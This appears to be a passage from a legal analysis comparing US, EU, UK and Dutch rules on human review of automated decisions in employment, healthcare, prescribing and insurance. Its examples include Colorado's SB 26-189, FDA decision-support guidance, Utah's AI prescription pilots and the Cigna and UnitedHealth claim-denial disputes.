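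Under Article 11, the courier must receive written reasons no later than the day the termination takes effect, and can then ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary national laws. If a country is late, a courier there has the same difficulty as a borrower under the Consumer Credit Directive.

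### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions in 2024, SB 24-205, and replaced it before it ever applied. The new law covers jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, healthcare and essential government services, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* contains the most detailed statutory definition of the reviewer among these laws. "Meaningful human review" is review by an individual whom the deployer has designated, who can approve, modify or override the decision, and who:

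- considers relevant, available primary evidence
- has training for the review
- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors

The Act doesn't define "primary evidence", but it must mean evidence closer to the events than the score is. In Ben's case, that would be the scan records and the repair log. This improves on California's "any other information that is relevant" because it directs the supervisor to the material the software used. The condition about not defaulting to the output is harder to apply because it concerns how the reviewer thinks. A supervisor who agrees with the software in 98 cases out of 100 may be deferring to it, or the software may be good.

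The provider has to support the reviewer. It must give the deployer instructions for human review, where applicable, and describe the system's known limitations.

#### Review does not take a decision outside the law

Careful review by a supervisor takes the warehouse outside California's privacy regulations but not outside Colorado's Act, which applies whenever an output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that there is no general exception for decisions that a human reviews. ZwillGen, another law firm, thought a company might still fall outside the Act if its reviewers examined every output alongside the inputs and exercised independent judgment, since the software might then not have influenced the outcome.

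The rules that the Colorado Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026 make that argument harder. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes a provision under which a score, ranking or recommendation is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the deployer reviews it before or while deciding. The company can rebut the presumption, but Staney expects it to need evidence of what else the reviewer looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree. The presumption seems fair because the company, unlike Ben, has that evidence or could have kept it.

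#### What Ben can ask for

Within 30 days of a decision that goes against him, Ben must receive a plain description of the decision and of the software's role in it. He can then ask to correct inaccurate data and request a meaningful human review, in which someone can reconsider the dismissal. Correction alone may not save his job, because the Act doesn't require companies to correct opinions, predictions or scores. He could have the scan records annotated and still have the same score.

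The notice can also help to expose a nominal review. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the notice to describe any human reviewer's role accurately. One of the draft's sample notices states that software was "the sole basis" for a decision, while another tells an employee that two people reviewed the software's recommendation. The attorney general can check an employer's claim that such a review took place.

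Companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted rules list relevant factors, including possible harm to the person, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence.

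This limit weakens the right more as more people ask for a review. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 job applicants, 3% of them ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take 100 hours, which a large employer would struggle to call unreasonable. If half of the applicants asked, the reviews would take almost 1,700 hours, and the employer would have a better case. Reviewing Ben's dismissal would take little work compared with what he stands to lose, so the warehouse should have to provide a review.

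The August draft was stricter about reviewers than the Act itself. Duane Morris (2026) summarises its main standards:

| Point | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Independence | Where feasible, the reviewer did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did |
| Knowledge | Training in the system and the subject, at a level that matches the harm at stake |
| Pressure | No steering by senior managers, and protection from retaliation |
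| Tools | No automated decision-making technology during the review |
| Deadlines | Confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45 |
| In the meantime | Suspend the adverse outcome where possible |
| Records | The reviewer's identity, training, evidence, timing and written reasons |

The independence rule would have kept Ben's supervisor from reviewing their own decision, and suspending the decision would have kept Ben in work until someone had read the repair log. Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026) reports that the October draft changed the standards for reviewers, so companies can't rely on this list, and each point depends on the adopted text.

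After adoption in November, the attorney general gives a formal opinion, the department files the rules with the secretary of state, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

#### Who is exempt, and who enforces

The Act doesn't give most patients a right to review, because it exempts hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, except in their role as employers. Insurers count as compliant if they follow Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms. The Act also excludes fraud prevention and medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the department's view that the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments, which is surprising because the Act lists public benefits among its subjects.

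Only the attorney general can enforce the right to review, so Ben cannot sue under the Act. Until 2030, a company that has not broken the law knowingly or repeatedly normally gets 60 days to fix a violation. For the first financial year, lawmakers gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this work and assumed it would need less than half of a full-time post, so a single warehouse worker's complaint is unlikely to be a priority.

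Businesses have the opposite worry. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise doesn't bind future decisions, and asked for at least a year between the final rules and the start of the duties. Crenshaw also complained that the department had published no estimate of the costs. The objection about the promise is reasonable, because companies will have had only a few weeks with the final rules when the duties begin.

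### The federal challenge

Whether anyone enforces Colorado's law in early 2027 depends on a lawsuit against the law it replaced. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to do so.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block SB 24-205, Colorado's 2024 AI law. According to Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, xAI argued that the law would violate free speech by forcing it to change what its chatbot Grok expresses; that it regulated conduct outside Colorado; that its key terms were too vague; and that it treated people unequally, because its ban on algorithmic discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress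 past discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later on the unequal treatment claim. This was the first time the federal government had acted against a state AI law under the order, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause that both xAI and Colorado had requested (Colorado Politics, *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules*, 2026). xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. If the adoption on 19 November started that period, it ends on 17 December 2026.

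Legal 500 explains that the pause also covers the 2026 replacement. The attorney general may not investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. The order doesn't invalidate the Act, so companies must still comply from 1 January 2027. But if the warehouse ignores Ben's request for a review that January and the court has not yet ruled, the attorney general cannot act on that violation even after the ruling, and nobody else can enforce the right.

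The challenge looks weaker against the new Act than against the old one, because the new Act dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exception for diversity, the Justice Department's main target. xAI could still object to the documents that providers must hand over, or to the law's application outside Colorado. None of the four arguments was directed at human review, but an injunction against the whole Act would also suspend the right to review.

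### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Reviewer's task and powers | Timing | Main exceptions | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Significant decision without qualifying human involvement | Analyses the output and other relevant information; can change the decision | Before the decision to stay outside the rules, or on appeal | No opt-out needed if people can appeal to a qualified human; some employment decisions | Fines per violation, higher if intentional |
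| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal using an automated system | Evaluates and corroborates the output from other sources | Before the decision | Corroboration may apply only if the system was the primary evaluator | Violation of the state Labor Code |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that software materially influenced | Considers primary evidence; can approve, modify or override | After the decision, on request | Reviews that are not commercially reasonable; most health organisations and insurers | Action by the attorney general only, currently on hold |
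| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervenes and considers the person's objections | After the decision, on request | Ban remains for many decisions based on sensitive data | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Italy's Decree 179, Article 41 | Final employment decision where the employer uses AI | Makes an effective and independent decision | Before the decision | Recruitment and selection of candidates | Decision is void |
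| EU Platform Work Directive | Restriction, suspension or termination of a platform worker's account | Takes the decision | Before the decision, with a further review on request | Applies through national law | Correction or compensation; fines up to the GDPR's higher limit |

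## When do health rules require a clinician to decide?

Colorado's right to human review leaves out most patients, who have to rely on health law instead. Health law has different rules for hospitals that use software to diagnose or treat patients and insurers that use it to decide whether to pay. American device law doesn't require a clinician to make a diagnosis, but companies face much less regulation if they leave the decision to one. The rules are stricter for insurers, because Medicare and several states require a clinician to review decisions to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

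### Decision support that a clinician can check

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and its maker may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, takes some decision support out of device law altogether. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance of 29 January, explains the four conditions. The software must:

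1. not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines
3. support a health professional, or give them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease
4. enable the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations

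Suppose Clara, 84, is in hospital with pneumonia. Software reads her symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, and suggests a drug to her doctor. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the supplier explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it works and how well it performed in studies. The software should also point out anything missing from the patient's record. Clara's doctor might see that the suggestion follows a particular guideline, that the supplier tested the software mostly on people under 70, and that Clara has had no recent kidney test. If the screen showed only the name of a drug, the doctor would have little to review.

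The FDA's definition of a professional includes nurses, pharmacists, physical therapists and technologists as well as doctors, as long as a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified them. Software that advises patients or their carers directly doesn't qualify for the exemption.

The fourth condition concerns the supplier's intent and doesn't require anyone to check what clinicians do. If Clara's doctor accepts every suggestion without reading the explanation, the software can still be exempt. California's privacy regulations also apply lighter rules when a human is involved, but only if the business has a reviewer who analyses the output. The FDA exemption gives suppliers a reason to make review possible, but leaves it to hospitals, professional standards and malpractice law to ensure that review happens.

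Adding a reviewer can't satisfy the first condition. Software that looks for tumours on a scan is a device even if a radiologist examines the same scan and can easily check the result. A statistical prediction based on a patient's records may be much harder to check, but it can still meet the condition. Part of the boundary therefore depends on the type of data and has little to do with how well a person can oversee the software.

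#### Urgent decisions

In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency links this to automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or miss a problem that the software didn't flag. The guidance cites a 2004 conference paper to support the claim that urgency makes this bias worse.

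Critics have questioned both the evidence and the legal basis for the FDA's reading. Senator Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the Senate health committee, asked in a letter what evidence on automation bias the FDA had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm to patients (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). The statute also doesn't mention urgency. The FDA's reading is still sensible, because a clinician who has two minutes to respond to an alarm can't independently review a summary of the studies behind it. But the agency hasn't said where urgency begins. It treats a prediction of a heart attack or stroke within 24 hours as urgent and a general estimate of future risk as not urgent, so suppliers have to decide for themselves how to treat a prediction for next week.

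### What the 2026 guidance changed

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision three weeks later. Its commissioner presented the January changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the 2022 and 6 January versions, finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation.

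The most useful change for suppliers concerns software that makes a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA read the third condition as requiring a list of options, so a tool that suggested one antibiotic for Clara was a device even if only one antibiotic made sense. A supplier could avoid this by adding drugs that no sensible doctor would choose. The FDA still reads the statute the same way, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance doesn't explain how a supplier should establish that only one option is appropriate. Because this is a decision not to enforce the law, a future FDA could reverse it without a change in the statute.

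| Software for health professionals | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that two drugs interact, based on their approved labelling | Not a device, if the professional can review the basis | Compares patient information with accepted sources |
| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms and history | Device rules not enforced | Only one option is appropriate |
| Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Device | Analyses a signal |
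| Drafts a report from a radiologist's written findings | Device rules not enforced | The radiologist has interpreted the image and finalises the report |
| Produces the findings from the image itself | Device | Analyses an image |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | Too urgent for independent review |

The FDA also moved its exclusion of urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, which changed the legal argument but not the result. It put more emphasis on usability, advising suppliers to show the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the clinician. This is good advice for oversight because a busy doctor won't read a long document about an algorithm, but it also lets the supplier decide what the doctor sees first.

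The guidance says little about AI in particular. Covington notes that the FDA didn't explain how it would treat medical chatbots for clinicians or AI-generated prescription renewals, although Utah announced a pilot of such renewals on the day the agency released its first revision.

### A device that needs no clinician to interpret its result

If software is a medical device, the FDA authorises it for a particular intended use, and that use determines what the clinician has to do. According to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018), on 11 April 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes (diabetic retinopathy) without needing a specialist to review the results. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* limits the device to detecting "more than mild" retinopathy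 in adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with retinopathy. A family doctor's practice can therefore take the photographs and act on the result itself. If the company had asked to sell the same algorithm as an aid for eye specialists, the authorised use would have included a specialist's interpretation. The FDA has to be satisfied that the device is safe and effective for the use the company proposes, but device law doesn't require that use to include a human diagnosis.

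### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that a professional can check. In 2017 the CJEU ruled in a French case, *Snitem*, that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, unsuitable drugs and excessive doses. The FDA lists similar warnings among its examples of software that need not be a device. A company may therefore be able to sell a drug-interaction checker in the United States without device regulation, but it must comply with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 to sell the same software in the EU.

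Under rule 11 of that regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, the second-lowest class. It goes into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the device before sale. That requirement also makes AI in a device high-risk under the AI Act, whose oversight duties will apply to such products from August 2028.

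Neither the device regulation nor the AI Act requires a doctor to make the diagnosis. A manufacturer can seek approval for an autonomous eye test if it can show that the test is safe and, once the AI Act's duties apply, that people can oversee it effectively. The GDPR may be the greater obstacle. If the result alone decides whether a patient gets treatment, a hospital would have to qualify for an exception to Article 22 and meet the article's stricter conditions for health data.

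### Utah's AI prescriptions

Device law regulates products, but American states also license the people who practise medicine. State laws that let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs in effect require a human to decide, although legislators wrote them to stop unqualified people from prescribing. Utah has begun to waive these laws for selected companies.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The state promises not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the company for these renewals. It also promises not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI, has no contact with the patient and is involved only as the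 named prescriber. The agreement therefore expressly provides for prescriptions issued in a clinician's name without any clinician's judgment. Patients who are harmed can still sue.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must pass complicated cases to a physician.

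The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases over which human review is due to shrink. In October 2026 Utah launched a second pilot, with the company Nolla Health, whose app photographs a patient's face and prescribes acne creams and gels, including to people who have never had them. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports the phases of the Nolla pilot.

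| Phase | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out |
| 2 | A clinician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it | For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them |
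| 3 | Clinicians check a random sample | A physician checks at least 10% once a month |

In the first phase, the physician is a human in the loop, who reviews prescriptions before patients can collect them. From the second phase on, the physician is a human on the loop and reviews prescriptions later, so a patient may already have collected the wrong drug by the time the review can stop them from continuing with it.

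#### Is agreement with doctors enough?

Nolla's AI can advance to the next phase only if it agrees with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and never misses a "hard stop", a sign that the patient shouldn't have the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). These are sensible tests, but 100 patients is a small sample. If the AI missed a hard stop in one patient in a hundred, there would be a 37% chance of no such error among the first 100. Sampling in the last phase could also miss errors. If five dangerous prescriptions went out in a month and the physician checked a random 10%, there would be a 59% chance that the sample included none of the five.

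Doctronic has published some results from its first phase. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases the AI required more information, which the doctors considered too cautious 31% of the time. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 prescriptions that a doctor wouldn't have renewed as they stood, and needlessly delayed about 87.

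An agreement rate of 91% would fail Nolla's test but might still be good, because doctors also disagree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. An earlier update, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the risk from the disagreements seen so far as "minor-to-moderate" at most and included no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. But the reviewers were approving renewals the AI had already prepared, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. A better test would have doctors decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answer.

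#### The medical board and the FDA

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The letter, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members, called on the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That addressed the board's worry about the first phase but not about the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. Utah made some concessions. It dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, HealthDay reports, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews at Nolla.

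Utah can waive only its own rules. Holland & Knight point out that federal prescription requirements and the FDA's authority over devices still apply. Both products look like devices under the wording of the FDA's guidance. Doctronic's AI deals with patients and issues a specific treatment decision, while Nolla's AI analyses photographs that count as medical images because they are used for a medical purpose. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, and its executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

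The FDA has not intervened so far. In January it told Politico that the issue was outside its purview (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*), and by July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). This helps both companies for now, but the agency could later decide that they need authorisation.

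### Illinois bans AI therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids companies to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist can use AI for appointments, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent before using it to record or transcribe sessions. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. If AI drafts a treatment plan, the therapist must review and approve it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

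The Act applies regardless of how well the AI performs, so a company can't earn an exemption with good results as it might in Utah. One reason to accept this strict rule is that a therapist responds to a client from one sentence to the next, and a weekly review of transcripts would come too late for someone in crisis. A reason to doubt it is that many people who can't find or afford a therapist will talk to a general chatbot anyway. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials, so a chatbot marketed for "wellness" may also fall outside it, depending on what it does.

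### Two disputes over refusals to pay

Health insurers use software in utilization review, the assessment of whether care is medically necessary. Two disputes that became public in 2023 made this a political issue. The Cigna dispute concerned whether doctors read the cases they refused, and the UnitedHealth dispute concerned whether staff could depart from a software prediction.

#### Cigna

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx. The system checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna considered the test or procedure acceptable. If it wasn't, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could sign off refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

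At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. That speed is an average over batches, so it doesn't show how long any doctor looked at a particular case, but under any plausible distribution the doctors had time to read at most a small share of the files.

Cigna replied that the reporting was biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and sped up payment for common, relatively cheap tests. It also stressed that the review happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It is fair to distinguish this from a refusal in advance, but a patient who has had the test may still have to pay for it.

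Customers sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some claims and let others go ahead, including one based on health plans under which a medical director was to determine medical necessity. The judge ruled only on whether the allegations, if true, could amount to a breach.

#### UnitedHealth

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth owns. It compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates how long they will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays very close to the predicted length.

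In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home care after 19 days although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family then paid for about a year until he died.

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because patients win about nine out of ten appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 refusals lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 succeed. Those 18 refusals were probably wrong, but they are weak evidence about the 9,980 that nobody appealed, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The figures are better evidence that appeals are a poor way to correct errors. Few of these patients are well enough to appeal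 while they recover.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The families could continue with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

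Both lawsuits therefore got past this stage at least partly because of statements about doctors in the insurers' documents. An insurer could respond by keeping its promise, but it could also rewrite the documents, so patients are safer relying on rules that apply regardless of the plan's wording.

### Who may refuse care under Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Private insurers provide the cover in Medicare Advantage. If an insurer expects to refuse care wholly or partly as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the case before the insurer issues its decision. The reviewer needs a current licence, knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria and, since January 2024, expertise in the relevant field of medicine, though not necessarily the same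 specialty as the patient's own doctor. If the patient appeals, a physician who wasn't involved in the first decision must review it.

The rules also require the insurer to consider the patient's medical history, their doctors' recommendations, and the clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained that an insurer can use an algorithm to help predict how long someone will need care, but can't end cover on the basis of the prediction alone. The insurer must look at the patient's condition at the time. An algorithm that decides from a large set of other people's data, without considering the individual patient, doesn't comply.

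Suppose nH Predict estimates that Clara will need 17 days in a nursing home after her pneumonia. On day 17 she still can't get out of bed without help. Under the CMS rules, the reviewer must consider the notes that record this and can't refuse further care on the grounds that similar patients had gone home by then. The reviewer might still lawfully conclude that she no longer meets Medicare's criteria.

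An approval doesn't need a clinician, so an insurer can let software approve care by itself. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect patients from wrongful refusals, and it lets insurers save staff time without putting patients' cover at risk. However, the rule doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a refusal.

In November 2024 CMS proposed additional rules to make insurers' use of AI equitable, but it left them out of its April 2025 final rule. The requirement for a professional's review did not depend on that proposal.

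### California's SB 1120 and similar state laws

When ProPublica published its report, California already required a licensed professional to make refusals on medical grounds. A doctor who signed a batch of refusals could at least claim to have met that requirement. SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, adds rules about the software and what the professional must do.

The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make those decisions by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances, which probably can't be done in 1.2 seconds. The software must also take account of the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about groups. The insurer must periodically review the software's performance and let regulators inspect the software.

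Other states passed laws with the same aim in 2025, but their wording differs:

| Law | Limit on software in a refusal | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | May not make the refusal "wholly or partly" | 1 September 2025 |
| Maryland HB 820 | May not deny, delay or change care, or replace the professional's role | 1 October 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | May not be the sole basis for the refusal | 1 January 2026 |
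| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must review the refusal personally and use independent judgment | 1 July 2026 |

Suppose software rates a back operation as probably unnecessary, and a doctor reads the rating and the patient's file before refusing to cover it. Nebraska's law allows this because the rating wasn't the only basis for the refusal. In Texas, the patient could argue that the software partly made the decision, and the insurer would answer that the doctor made the whole decision and used the rating as information. If the patient's interpretation of the law is right, a Texas insurer would be wise to hide the rating until the doctor has reached their own view.

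These laws don't protect everyone in the state. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to handle the claims. Most Americans with cover from an employer are in such a plan, and federal law largely exempts these plans from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage members also rely mainly on the federal rules. SB 1120 may therefore not protect a worker in Los Angeles, even if the same insurer must follow it when deciding a neighbour's case.

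### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly, has seldom required approval before treatment. In January 2026 CMS began a planned six-year test of such approvals in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington under a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, implants that stimulate nerves, and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. The test excludes emergency and inpatient-only services.

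CMS requires an appropriately licensed clinician, not a machine, to make any final decision that a service doesn't meet Medicare's requirements. A provider can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. Providers can resubmit a request after a refusal, and the usual right to appeal remains if Medicare refuses the claim.

The main objection is that CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so they earn more when they refuse more, and the clinicians who confirm the refusals work for them. CMS adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work, and successful appeals should expose some bad decisions. But Colorado's August draft would have kept reviewers independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, whereas WISeR places the reviewer inside a company with a financial interest in the decision. A licence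 shows that the clinician is competent to judge whether a patient needs knee surgery, but it does not remove that interest.

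## Does a nominal sign-off satisfy the law?

A bank can't escape the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve credit refusals without examining them. Under the AI Act, the bank usually doesn't need an employee to approve each refusal, and approvals alone don't show that its oversight is effective. US credit law requires the bank to give reasons for a refusal but doesn't require a human reviewer, so a sign-off doesn't affect whether the bank complies.

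### The test under the GDPR

The main test is in the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, often called WP251. They require an organisation to ensure that human oversight is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The AEPD adds that the reviewer must take an active part in the decision and have some influence on it.

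A reviewer can examine every case carefully and still fail this test. A trainee may read each loan application closely but have no power to approve one that the software has refused. A branch manager may have that power but see only the score. In both cases, the bank's decisions would probably still count as solely automated.

The guidelines also describe a process that passes, in which software produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding. The Dutch authority's 2025 draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, explains why the other factors matter. Software may treat an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. A reviewer can spot these mistakes only if they are allowed to look beyond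 the data the software used and, where necessary, contact the person concerned.

The test applies less clearly to a reviewer who always agrees with the software. Read literally, the guidelines' requirement of "actual influence on the result" would disqualify even a careful reviewer whose software happened to be right all month. A more sensible reading is that reviewers have influence if they would have changed a wrong result. Baum and Laux make a similar point about people who monitor a system and deliberately don't step in, but would have stopped a defective result. But a court can't observe what a reviewer would have done, so it has to infer this from how the organisation set up the review and what its reviewers did in other cases.

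Passing the test isn't always enough, because a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

### How the Dutch authority applies it

The Dutch authority has turned the test into practical questions for organisations. It published the final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In the draft, the authority stressed that its questions are not a checklist, because the answers depend on the decision.

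Many of the questions concern what reviewers see on the screen. A risk score in red can suggest guilt, and people tend to hold on to the first information they see. An employee who sees "refuse" before opening the application may judge the software's answer instead of the applicant. The authority suggests that reviewers decide some cases before they see the output. It also suggests adding the files of randomly chosen people whom the software didn't select, so that reviewers can't assume there is something wrong with every file.

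Software can also leave reviewers with too few options. A loan officer who could once offer a smaller loan but can now only click yes or no has had to adapt to the software. In the authority's view, the more a reviewer has to adapt, the more automated the decision becomes.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations consider meaningful intervention impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes. Under the draft, a reviewer needs only a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, and can work in a team with someone who knows it better. That seems enough when the reviewer can check the result against the file, but it helps much less when a score rests on a thousand data points and the reviewer has no other evidence about the applicant.

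#### The tax office

In August 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority applied its final guidance to the Dutch tax office, which was using more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for extra attention. The authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) reports that, by the tax office's own account, people were involved after selection in more than three-quarters of the tools. Almost 15% had no human involvement, and for a few the tax office didn't know whether there was any. The authority did not take the first figure as proof of compliance. It told the tax office to find out whether the involvement was meaningful and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025.

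According to the letter, a review can fail even if the reviewer is willing. The review may not be meaningful enough if the employee can't see all the relevant data, can't take individual circumstances into account, is under time pressure or has to use a confusing system. The decision may then count as solely automated. The authority also rejected the idea that an organisation may let software decide as long as a person can intervene afterwards.

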